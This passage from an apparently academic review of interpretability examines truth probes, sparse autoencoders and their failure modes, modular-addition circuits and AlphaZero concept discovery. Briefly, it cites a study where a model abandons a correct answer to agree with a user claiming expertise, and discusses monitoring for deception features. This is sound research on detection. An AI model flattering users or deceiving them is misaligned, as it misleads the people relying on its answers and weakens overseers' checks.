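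Ying and colleagues tested the widest range of cases, mainly on a model with 70 billion weights. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. They did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, in two other situations. In one, the model gave up its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against what the user expected. The near-chance result on this second set fits neither a probe for literal truth, which should get the set backwards, nor a probe for meeting expectations, which should get it right.

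A single probe trained on all the cases worked well. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions ranging from ones that work in every domain to ones that work in only one. But success with joint training is weak evidence for a general concept of truth. Suppose one unit in a model represents whether a factual statement is true and another represents whether an answer to a user is honest, so that factual statements give $(\pm1, 0)$ and answers to users give $(0, \pm1)$. A probe trained only on facts has weights $(1, 0)$ and gives every answer to a user a score of zero. A probe trained on both has weights $(1, 1)$ and classifies both kinds correctly, even though the model has no single direction that means "true".

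Ying and colleagues raise this possibility, and their interventions give it some support. In a smaller model, they added each direction to the activity and measured how much this raised the probability of a correct answer relative to a wrong one. Most directions for single domains raised it slightly, but the general direction lowered it slightly. The general direction might still be useful for monitoring a model that doesn't use it, much as a probe can read an object's pose from a network that only outputs categories.

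None of these experiments rules out the human simulator, because people already know which country Paris is in. A better test would be to train a probe on statements where popular belief is correct and test it on statements where popular belief is wrong. That would separate truth from popular opinion but not from informed opinion. To address that, a researcher could take the training labels from people who do long sums in their heads, and use a calculator to check the probe on sums those people get wrong. If the probe matched the calculator, it would be doing more than predicting the labellers' answers. A mismatch would be hard to interpret, because Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions are weak for sums with several steps. The test therefore needs a task that the model can do reliably and the labellers can't.

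## Do sparse autoencoders recover the distinctions a network uses?

Unlike TCAV and truth probes, sparse autoencoders do not require a researcher to think of the concepts in advance. They break a layer's activity down into thousands or millions of latents, which people or language models label afterwards. The method might therefore find distinctions that nobody has a word for, but only if the latents match something the network uses.

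### How a layer can hold more features than units

The usual case for sparse autoencoders assumes superposition. A layer can hold more features than units if most features are absent most of the time. Suppose that a layer has only two units and represents three topics along directions 120 degrees apart:

$$f_{\text{coffee}} = (1,\,0), \quad f_{\text{horses}} = (-0.5,\,0.87), \quad f_{\text{music}} = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

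A text about coffee alone gives the activity $(1, 0)$. Its projections on the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so later units that turn negative numbers into zero would pick up only "coffee". A text about coffee and horses gives $(0.5, 0.87)$, with projections of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both topics still show up, but at half strength. In a text about all three topics, the directions cancel out and the activity is zero, so the scheme works only if the topics rarely occur together.

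With many features, the activity $x$ is a sum

$$x = \sum_j a_j f_j$$

in which only a few of the strengths $a_j$ differ from zero. Researchers can record $x$, but they know neither the directions $f_j$ nor the strengths. A sparse autoencoder tries to work out both.

In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical argument that sparse coding can recover the distinctions a network uses. They assume that hidden variables, such as whether an elephant is present, generate the data, and they admit that this assumption is somewhat controversial. If a network learns to classify the data as well as possible, and all the variables matter for its task, then its activity is a linear function of them. When few variables are active at once, sparse coding can recover them under known conditions, though not their order. To illustrate, they add a network's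 activity for a picture of an elephant to its activity for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum is close to its activity for a picture of both.

### Two networks with two objectives

The autoencoder turns the activity $x$ into a list of latent activations $z$, then uses the list to build an approximation $\hat x$:

$$z = \rho(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

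Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent. In the standard version, $\rho$ turns negative numbers into zero and training reduces the loss

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The first term measures the error in reconstructing the activity. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the activations, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. Researchers fix the length of every latent's direction at 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could double the lengths and halve the activations, which would halve the penalty without making the activations any sparser. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

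A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the activity of one layer of a network from a few active latents, while the network itself is trained on a different task, such as predicting the next word. On a theory that ties content to training, a latent has at most the function of helping with the reconstruction. Whether it is also a feature of the network depends on whether later layers use the same distinction, which the autoencoder's loss doesn't measure.

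Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has an example in which the two come apart. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use it too. A network represents three colours and three shapes, each along its own direction. Six latents are enough to reconstruct any coloured shape, with two active at a time. Now let the directions for blue, $b$, and square, $s$, be at right angles and have length 1. The activity for a blue square is $b + s$, and an autoencoder can reconstruct it in two ways:

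$$b + s \;=\; 1\cdot b + 1\cdot s \;=\; \sqrt2\cdot\frac{b+s}{\sqrt2}$$

An autoencoder can represent a blue square with separate "blue" and "square" latents, each active at 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. It can also use a single "blue square" latent active at $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about 1.41. Both reconstruct the input perfectly, so training favours the single latent because its penalty is lower. If the autoencoder has room for nine latents, training therefore favours one for each colour-shape pair. Penalising the number of active latents instead of the sum of their activations gives the same preference, because the single latent replaces two.

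The network may never use "blue square" as a single feature, since one later unit might read the colour and another the shape. Turning up the "blue square" latent would then affect both units and seem to confirm the label, although nothing in the network responds to the pair. The autoencoder would also learn only eight of the nine latents if its training data contained no red triangles. Those eight couldn't reconstruct a red triangle exactly, because latent activations can't be negative. The network itself could still handle one easily, because it represents colour and shape separately.

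*Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* proposes a definition that excludes such combinations, requiring a true feature to play a causal role in the network and be in its most basic form. This test can be hard to apply even to data that researchers make themselves. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reported that a small autoencoder had learned combinations instead of the true features, but one of its authors later accepted a reader's objection that the intended features in the first dataset weren't the true ones.

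The same arithmetic explains a failure called feature absorption. Suppose that a layer represents "animal" along $a$ and "horse" along $h$, at right angles, so that a horse gives $a + h$. Using both latents gives a sparsity penalty of 2. The autoencoder can cut 0.59 from this penalty if it gives horses a separate latent along $(a+h)/\sqrt2$ and uses the "animal" latent only for other animals. The "animal" latent then does not activate for horses, even though the layer still represents them as animals. A researcher who used that latent to detect animals would miss every horse, and looking at its strongest examples would not reveal the problem.

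### How latents get their labels

A large autoencoder has too many latents for people to label by hand, so researchers usually have a language model write a short description of each latent from passages on which it is active. To score the description, a model uses it to predict how active the latent will be on other passages, and researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Two other tests, "detection" and "fuzzing", take less compute. In detection, the model uses the description to identify which passages contain a token that activates the latent. In fuzzing, the model is given passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether those are the tokens that activate the latent.

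These scores can miss a mistake about rare cases. Suppose that a latent responds to the letters "coff", and that a million words of text contain "coffee" 200 times and "coffin" 5 times. If the labelling model reads twenty random examples, the chance that all of them contain "coffee" is

$$\left(\frac{200}{205}\right)^{20} \approx 0.61$$

The model will then probably write the label "coffee". That label correctly predicts 200 of the latent's 205 activations and makes no false predictions, so its score is nearly perfect. Showing the model only the strongest activations could make the problem worse, because it would leave out "coffin" altogether if that word activated the latent a little less.

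A real latent behaves much like this one. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce results that Anthropic published in 2024 for its model Claude 3 Sonnet. They used Llama 3.1, an openly released model with 8 billion weights and 32 layers, and existing autoencoders with about 32,000 latents per layer. A latent in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" also responded to "coffin". When the researchers turned this latent far down and gave the model a sentence about five people at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Another latent, labelled "Morocco", responded to "morsel" and "morals".

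Ronge and colleagues conclude that these latents represent strings of letters instead of concepts, which undermines the claim that autoencoders extract interpretable features. The case against the label is strong, but a latent for "coff" might still match a distinction that the network uses at layer 29. That layer is close to the output, where the model has to choose a next token, and both words can begin with the token "coff". Turning the latent down removed the word but left the idea of a coffin in place, which fits this reading.

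They also found latents that matched their labels. One in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. The researchers wrote sentences at four levels of relevance to coffee, and the latent's activity rose with each level. The model normally continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but it continued with coffee after the researchers turned the latent up. Latents for sadness, for lists and for phrases such as "would have" also responded to the text their labels described and changed the output as expected.

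That layer had four more latents with labels about coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to suit each of the five labels and measured how strongly every latent responded. The intended latent responded most strongly for only two of the five lists. For the words about coffee's "cultural significance", the latent with that label scored 1.09 and the general coffee latent scored 4.16. Another latent was labelled as being about drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", but it responded to words that follow "cup of" or "drank", including "poison". A latent in layer 15 had a label about climate change but was active on almost 97% of all tokens.

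These are selected examples, so we can't use them to estimate how many labels are wrong. But they show that a convincing label for one latent is little reason to trust another latent's label.

### Good scores from random networks

Even accurate labels may describe the text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and erased what the models had learned by replacing the weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of both the randomized and original models, and had a language model label and score 100 latents from each autoencoder.

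For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the random and trained versions overlapped. The scores were near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. A model with random weights predicts text very badly, so nothing it learned can explain why its latents get good labels. The good labels probably come from the text itself, since most words are rare and a random network passes on enough information for an autoencoder to tell them apart.

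Most latents in the random models responded to only one token or very few, at every depth, while latents in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that some of them respond to more abstract properties. The label scores also separated random from trained models better when the models were small. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average label score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found a trained model's learned features, not that the model lacks them.

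Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each data point was the sum of about 20 of them. Some directions occurred far more often than others, as features of real text presumably do. They trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for each data point, recovered 43%.

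When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three autoencoders recovered almost none. The failure therefore depends on the autoencoder's design as well as the data, and a better design might avoid more of it. But a researcher couldn't have told from reconstruction quality alone which autoencoder had found the directions.

Korznikov and colleagues next turned to real language models and prevented parts of the autoencoder from learning. In one version, the latents' directions stayed at random values. In another, they could move only a limited distance from them, and in a third, the weights that determine what activates each latent were random. These are the overall results they report:

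| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading known concepts from single latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Precise edits to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The limited-movement version is less random than it may sound, because each direction only has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, it can reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its start, so training can still move it substantially toward a real feature. Even so, full training hardly improves scores on the tests, so a good score is weak evidence that the latents are the network's own units.

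### Changing the size changes the latents

Latents in a smaller autoencoder often split into several in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. Ronge and colleagues cite a series of autoencoders from Anthropic in which the one with about 1 million latents had a single latent for San Francisco, the one with 4 million had two, and the one with 34 million had eleven. If latents were the network's units, the larger autoencoders should have kept the existing latents and added those the smaller ones had missed.

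Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to compare autoencoders of different sizes. They trained eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They then added latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. A drop in error means the new latent carries information that the smaller autoencoder lacked, while a rise means it overlaps with existing latents, so the reconstruction includes the same information twice. In the autoencoder with 1,536 latents, 657 of them, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the autoencoder with 768, so the smaller autoencoder was incomplete.

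Other latents in the larger autoencoders each resembled several latents in a smaller one, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square". To break such latents down, Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents, and it reconstructed each direction from about four of its own 2,304 items. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into items for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words beginning with E. They then gave a language model descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

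They conclude that no size of autoencoder yields a unique and complete set of latents that can't be divided further. This seems right, but there is no more reason to treat the parts of "Einstein" as the network's units than to treat the whole latent as one. The parts come from another autoencoder with its own sparsity objective, and they account for only 55% of the variation in the latents' directions. A model that has to complete sentences about relativity might well use "Einstein" as a single item. Dividing the latent's direction into parts can't show whether it does, but intervening on the model could.

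Latents can change even when the autoencoder's size stays the same. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that autoencoders that perform similarly may have different latents. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that individual latents vary between training runs while the subspaces they occupy are reproducible. The network may therefore have a stable subspace for coffee, for example, without a fixed set of directions inside it.

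### A replacement with a mechanism of its own

Researchers often use a transcoder to explain a computation. It resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so it can stand in for the layer. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how a transcoder can get the right outputs by the wrong method. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, presents the work as an informal note and has low confidence in its claims.

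The original network in his example calculates the absolute value of each number in a list, using two units per number:

$$y_i = \rho(x_i) + \rho(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs with many zeros learns these units almost exactly. Olah then repeated one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, many times in the training data. The transcoder learned a latent that responds to $p$ as a whole and outputs $p$, although the original network does not treat $p$ specially. This latent gives the right answer with one active latent instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

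The two mechanisms give the same output for $p$ but compute it differently. Suppose the memorised latent has activation $\rho(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, which equals 1 at $p$, and sends this value to the first three outputs. If $x_2$ falls from 1 to 0.9, the latent's activation falls to 0.9, and so does its contribution to the first output. In the original network, the first output stays at 1 because it depends only on $x_1$. Someone using the transcoder to explain the network would wrongly conclude that $x_2$ affects the first output.

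Olah reduced the problem by adding a term to the transcoder's loss that penalizes differences between how its outputs and the original network's respond to small changes in the input. In this small example, the memorised latent disappeared. He doesn't expect a perfect match in real networks, because superposition should blur these responses.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that an explanation can produce a model's outputs through steps the model doesn't use. For an explanation to be faithful, they also require its intermediate results to match the model's activity at each layer, over a chosen set of inputs. Olah's transcoder could meet this stricter standard for everything that passes from one layer to the next. Its mismatch with the model lies within a single layer and appears only when someone changes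 the input slightly.

### Meaning as use, and knowledge without a feature

Smith's criticism extends beyond the colour-and-shape example to what he calls the strong feature hypothesis, the claim that everything a network computes consists of features, each with its own direction and each understandable in isolation. If this were true, a long enough list of labelled latents would describe the network completely, and someone could check a model for dangerous features by going through the list. Smith, who works on sparse autoencoders himself, accepts that networks represent many things along directions but doubts that they represent everything this way.

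He argues that a feature's meaning is its use in the network. While studying how small language models handle relative clauses, he found latents that seemed to mark nouns as singular or plural. The examples that activated them most strongly across a whole dataset suggested something narrower, so a label based on those examples would have missed what the latents did in the clauses. A network might also count how many times it has repeated some internal step. The count would affect the computation but correspond to nothing in the text, so no collection of passages would reveal it.

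This is close to Millikan's view that content depends on what a consumer needs, and it has the same problem of how to choose the consumer. If one later layer uses a latent to make a verb agree with its subject and another uses it to predict a topic, the latent may have no single meaning to put in a label.

His other argument concerns tacit representation, an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system represents something explicitly if some part of it stands for that thing, and tacitly if it behaves accordingly without such a part. A chess player may picture the board explicitly, but the rule for moving a knight could exist only in how the player's habits work together. Not every rule can be explicit, because the player would then need another rule for applying each one, and so on without end.

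Smith also discusses AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Suppose it chooses move A over move B because the positions it reached through A turned out better on average. The program must store its final choice somewhere, but no single state has to represent the reason for it. As far as anyone knows, language models don't contain an explicit search of this kind, so the example shows only that a capable system can work this way.

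If Smith is right, the lack of a latent for a fact, a goal or a plan doesn't show that the model lacks it. The argument is hard to test because autoencoders always leave part of the model's activity unexplained. However large that part is, a critic can attribute it to tacit knowledge and a defender to features that a larger autoencoder would find. A better test would be to build a simplified model from the known latents alone and see which abilities it loses. If some ability stayed missing no matter how many latents researchers added, that would support Smith's argument.

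### Is it enough for latents to be useful?

A defender of sparse autoencoders can give up the claim that latents are the network's own units and argue that they only need to be useful, which doesn't require them to match the network's distinctions. Leask and colleagues recommend this approach and advise researchers to try autoencoders of several sizes and keep the one that suits the task.

Whether the defence succeeds depends on what the latents are used for. They are useful for deciding where to look in a network. Leask and colleagues cite work that used them to find a mechanism in GPT-2 that researchers already knew from other methods. A latent that mixes two features can still lead a researcher to the right part of the network, and later experiments can correct the label.

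Sparse autoencoders have a weaker record at controlling models. Ronge and colleagues amplified a latent labelled as being about tennis and prompted the model with "My favorite sport is". The answer changed from baseball to soccer. Tennis appeared only with stronger amplification, and the model then went on to other sports. Similarly, a developer who turned down the "references to coffee" latent in layer 29 would also have changed what the model writes about funerals. And if partly random autoencoders allow equally precise edits, as Korznikov and colleagues found, successful edits are no evidence that the latents describe how the model works.

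The defence fails for claims that something is absent. To show that a model has no feature for deceiving its users, a researcher would need a complete list of its features, and even a long list would be unreliable if some latents had partly absorbed others. The researcher would also have to rule out tacit representation.

Usefulness also doesn't answer the question about blue squares, but an intervention might. Hu and colleagues distinguish showing that a component affects behaviour from showing what it does, and they recommend predictions that differ between the possible roles. Let $E(v)$ be the change in some later unit when a researcher adds the direction $v$ to the activity. The interaction between blue and square is then

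$$I = E(b + s) - E(b) - E(s)$$

If the later unit adds twice the blueness to three times the squareness, the two directions have an effect of 5 together and effects of 2 and 3 alone, so $I = 0$ and the pair has no effect beyond the sum of its parts. If the unit instead calculates $\rho(\text{blue} + \text{square} - 1)$, then starting from zero neither direction has any effect alone and both together have an effect of 1, so $I = 1$. That unit responds specifically to the combination of blue and square, even though the layer below stores colour and shape separately. In a large network almost any two directions will interact a little, so researchers would have to compare the result with the interaction between unrelated pairs.

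## Can people understand features for which they have no concept?

Boge worried that successful networks may rely on features that people lack the concepts to understand. The problem is less serious if people can acquire the missing concepts. Two cases suggest that they sometimes can: a tiny network that adds numbers and a chess program that plays better than any person.

### Adding numbers on a circle

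In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the small network described earlier, which adds numbers by moving around a circle. It adds two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37, the remainder when 150 is divided by 113. The network received each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right.

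On its circle, the network places the number $a$ at the angle $wa$, where

$$w = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

for some whole number $k$, called the frequency, and represents the position by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$. Adding $b$ means turning through a further angle $wb$, which the network does with two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

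It then gives every possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. The remainder takes care of itself, because 113 steps always make a whole number of turns.

The method is easy to follow on a clock face, with 12 numbers instead of 113 and $k = 1$, so that each number is 30 degrees further round than the last. To add 9 and 5, start with their positions. The number 9 is at 270 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine −1, and 5 is at 150 degrees, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The identities give

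$$\cos = 0 \times (-0.87) - (-1) \times 0.5 = 0.5, \qquad \sin = (-1)\times(-0.87) + 0 \times 0.5 = 0.87$$

These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, the angle of 2 on the clock. The answer 2 therefore scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers and $k = 1$, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. The network uses five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds the scores. At frequency 14, an answer wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, that wrong answer gets a total of about 1.4 and the right one gets 5.

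These features match no everyday way of grouping numbers. The circle for frequency 14 puts 3 almost next to 11 and almost opposite 7.

### Evidence for the mechanism

Part of the evidence comes from the weights. The network could use 56 frequencies to represent its input numbers, but only six have any real strength, and later parts of the network use five of them. The weights that produce the output scores can be rebuilt with less than 0.55% error from just ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies.

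The activity along these directions also follows the identities closely. For the cosine at frequency 14, Nanda and colleagues measured

$$44.6\cos(wa)\cos(wb) - 43.6\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

where the identity requires the two numbers to be equal. Across the ten directions, the predicted sine or cosine of the sum accounts for 93% to 98% of the variation. Most of the individual units fit the account too. A simple formula with a single frequency explains at least 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 units that do the combining.

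The interventions are the most convincing evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. When the researchers removed the ten directions from the activity of the 512 units, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from guessing equally among 113 answers. So the network has no other way to reach the right answer that could hide the effect of the removal, as networks in other experiments may have.

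The features alone give slightly better answers than the whole network, because the rest of its activity makes the answers slightly worse. But the loss on the training sums doesn't explain why the network learned them. By about 1,400 passes through the training data, the network had memorised the answers and already had a very low loss on those sums. The circles developed over the next 8,000 passes, and the network began to get new sums right only then. The researchers attribute the change to weight decay, a part of training that keeps shrinking the weights. The circles work with smaller weights than a memorised table needs, and networks trained without weight decay or a similar pressure never made the change.

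### Three accounts of one layer

Even this network was not fully understood in 2023. Nanda and colleagues knew what went into the layer of 512 units and what came out, and by checking every possible input they found that the layer in effect multiplied sines and cosines together. But they didn't explain how it did this with units that can't multiply two numbers directly, since each unit only adds up its inputs and turns negative totals into zero.

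A later hypothesis was that the layer used squares. For any two numbers,

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}$$

so 3 times 5 is 16 minus 1. Units of this kind can approximate the curve of a square with short straight pieces, so a group of them could multiply in this roundabout way.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found something different in a closely related network that adds modulo 59 and always averages its two inputs before they reach the layer. The average of two points on a circle is the point halfway between them, and its angle is $w(a+b)/2$. This is half the angle the network needs, so the layer has to double it.

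To do this, the units divide the work among themselves. Each unit has its own offset $\phi$, and it responds most strongly when the halfway point is at the matching angle. It then raises or lowers the score for each answer $c$ according to $\cos(wc + 2\phi)$. If the offsets are spread evenly around the circle, adding up the units' contributions approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \rho\Big(\cos\big(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)+\phi\big)\Big)\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

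Here $\rho$ turns negative numbers into zero. The result is two thirds of the earlier score. Each unit supplies one rectangle in a Riemann sum, which estimates the area under a curve.

In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the rectangles came within 3% to 5% of the true integral. They also wanted to bound the error without running the network on every input, because a complete table of answers would predict the layer perfectly without explaining it. The best bounds they could prove were 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. The gap between 5% and 70% roughly measures what they still don't understand, such as how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, every unit took in and passed on the same main frequency, and the measured errors in that group were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

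Averaging should fail when $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle, because the point halfway between them is the centre, which has no angle to double. But the network's scores hardly depended on how far apart the two numbers were. Yip and colleagues traced this to a second, weaker response in the same units, at twice the main frequency, which is strongest when the main response fails.

The new account describes a network related to the 2023 one, so it doesn't prove that the original layer works the same way. It changes the explanation of how a layer computes the features, but the directions still represent the sine and cosine of an angle. A researcher can therefore know what a feature represents without knowing how the network computes it.

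### The right mathematics has to exist already

The addition network shows that people can understand a feature that matches no everyday concept, but Nanda and colleagues did so using a concept they already had. Mathematicians have been breaking patterns down into sines and cosines for two centuries, so the researchers knew what to look for and could recognise the circles.

A network that multiplies modulo 113 shows what happens when researchers look for the wrong thing. In terms of ordinary frequencies, such a network seems to use all of them at once, and earlier work suggested that its method was less interpretable than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this is an artefact of the analysis. Multiplication becomes addition if each number is written as a power of a fixed number. Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3 are

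$$3^1 = 3,\quad 3^2 = 2,\quad 3^3 = 6,\quad 3^4 = 4,\quad 3^5 = 5,\quad 3^6 = 1$$

The numbers 2 and 4 equal $3^2$ and $3^4$ modulo 7, so they can be multiplied by adding the exponents. The result is $3^6$, which equals 1 modulo 7, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. When the numbers are arranged by exponent instead of by size, the multiplication network also uses only a few frequencies, and its units fall into clear groups.

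So a feature that looks incomprehensible may only need a better description. But both tasks come from a branch of mathematics that people had long since worked out, and a network trained on proteins or medical scans may learn something that no existing mathematics describes.

### Looking for what only the machine knows

Chess is a harder test because there is no formula for good play to compare the network with. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) still found many strong correspondences between the network's internal activity and human chess concepts.

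Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that the machine knows and people don't. They write $M$ for what the machine knows and $H$ for what people know, so these concepts belong to $M - H$. The concepts that McGrath and colleagues found belong to the overlap, $M \cap H$. A published version of the work, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, gives a famous example from Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that surprised both him and the commentators, and players still discuss it.

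To find candidates, the researchers used AlphaZero's search through possible moves. If the program prefers one continuation for a reason, then something in the network's activity should tend to be higher along that line of play than along worse ones. The researchers looked for a direction $v$ with this property. Let $z_t^+$ be the activity in one layer after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ the activity at the same point in a worse line. They then solved

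$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t$$

where $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the entries in $v$. Keeping this sum low favours directions that involve few units. In practice the left side has to exceed the right by some margin, since a $v$ made entirely of zeros would otherwise satisfy every condition.

In an invented example with two units, two moves and a margin of 1, the activity is $(3, 2)$ and then $(4, 1.5)$ in the preferred line, and $(1, 1)$ and then $(3, 2)$ in the worse one. The differences are $(2, 1)$ and $(1, -0.5)$. The best solution is $v = (1, 0)$, which ignores the second unit because its activity is higher in the preferred line after one move but lower after two. The problem is convex, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best overall.

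The method covers plans chosen to increase something, such as the activity of the player's pieces, and plans chosen to avoid something, such as the loss of a piece. For the second kind, the inequality is reversed. The researchers ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them might be arbitrary.

### Two filters

Most of the directions found this way are probably useless, so the researchers kept only the concepts they could teach to another AI. For each concept, they collected chess positions in which it applied, called prototypes, and used them to train an AI that didn't already know the concept. The concept passed if this training helped the AI play other positions of the same kind. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

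The novelty filter compared AlphaZero's games with games between people. The researchers fed positions from both through AlphaZero's network and tested which set of activity could better reconstruct the direction $v$. Suppose $v = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and the third unit never varies in human games. Activity from the human games can then reconstruct only $(0.6, 0, 0)$, which leaves a squared error of 0.64. If activity from AlphaZero's games varies in all three units, it can reconstruct $v$ completely, so $v$ counts as new. This filter removed 27.1% of the candidates that had passed the earlier filter, so fewer than 18 in every 1,000 candidates passed both.

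The filter only compares games, so an idea that passes as "new" could be one that grandmasters understand but avoid in their own games. Neither filter tests whether AlphaZero relies on $v$.

The concepts that passed are hard to put into words, and the researchers warn that any label would oversimplify them. In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are gathered near the black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero pulls its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the black king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

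### Four grandmasters

The researchers taught the concepts by example instead of inventing new words for them. Four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions, first solved puzzles built from the prototypes without help. They then studied puzzles along with AlphaZero's moves, and finally solved a new set based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. Three players had 12 puzzles in each test and the fourth had 16, so the percentages can be converted back into numbers of puzzles.

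| Player | First test | Final test | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 5 |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) | 3 |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 2 |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) | 1 |

Together, the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. All four improved, which would happen one time in sixteen if each player were equally likely to do better or worse. This suggests the lesson helped, but the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before, and results on puzzles that share a concept are not independent.

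The larger problem is that Schut and colleagues describe no control group. The two tests used different puzzles, and the second set may have been easier. The players may also have become used to the format. A grandmaster who got no credit for the natural attacking move in the first test might learn from AlphaZero's solutions that such moves are often wrong in these puzzles, and then look harder for alternatives without having learned any particular concept. A fair control would give other grandmasters the same amount of practice with AlphaZero's moves in randomly chosen positions, then the same final test. The researchers did make a similar comparison with the AI students, which gained nothing from positions chosen with a random direction.

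Even if the lesson worked, the players may have learned something other than AlphaZero's concept. They saw positions and moves, not the direction $v$, and many rules can fit a handful of examples. Someone who studied the retreating queen might conclude that players should regroup when an attack has stalled. This rule would often lead to AlphaZero's move, and it uses only ideas that chess players already have.

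The researchers' description allows for this possibility. They report that the grandmasters understood and appreciated the plans, and that the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that break with traditional principles. They also count new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as part of $M - H$, the knowledge that only the machine has. On this broad definition, a new combination of old ideas belongs in $M - H$, and a player who learns it has learned something from AlphaZero. A player who wants to win games need not care whether the combination exactly matches the distinction that AlphaZero draws.

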